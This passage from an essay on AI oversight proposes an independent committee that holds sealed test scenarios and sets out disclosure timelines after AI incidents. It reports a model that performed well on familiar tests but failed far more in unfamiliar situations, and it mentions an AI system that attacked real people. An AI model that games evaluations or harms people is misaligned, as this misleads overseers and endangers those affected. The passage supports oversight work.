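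An independent committee could hold those sealed scenarios and compare a model's results on them with its results on published ones. In the earlier example, a model tuned to familiar situations failed 4% of the time on the test and 20% of the time in unfamiliar situations. With 100 runs of each kind, that difference is 3.6 standard errors, so the committee would almost certainly notice it. The nearest existing arrangement is METR's investigation of Anthropic. Its initial term is eight weeks, which both sides can extend. But it began after the harm, and Anthropic chose the investigator and agreed the terms. A committee comparable to a data monitoring committee would need access from the start and the right to report a dangerous result to an authority if the developer did nothing.

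Confidential reports to an authority are suitable for findings that would help attackers or that rest on very few test runs. These reports need a fixed publication date, because without one the authority just becomes another party keeping the findings secret. The European timetable of monthly updates and a final report would work if the public received a version of each.

Urgent dangers need faster disclosure. A developer could warn affected organisations and other testers of the same model within a day, publish the facts within about a week, as Anthropic and AISI both did, and wait to explain the events until it has rerun them. In 2026 that explanation took about six weeks in one case and eleven in the other. Until the explanation came, the public would know that an AI system had attacked real people but not why, and some readers would suspect the developer of hiding something.
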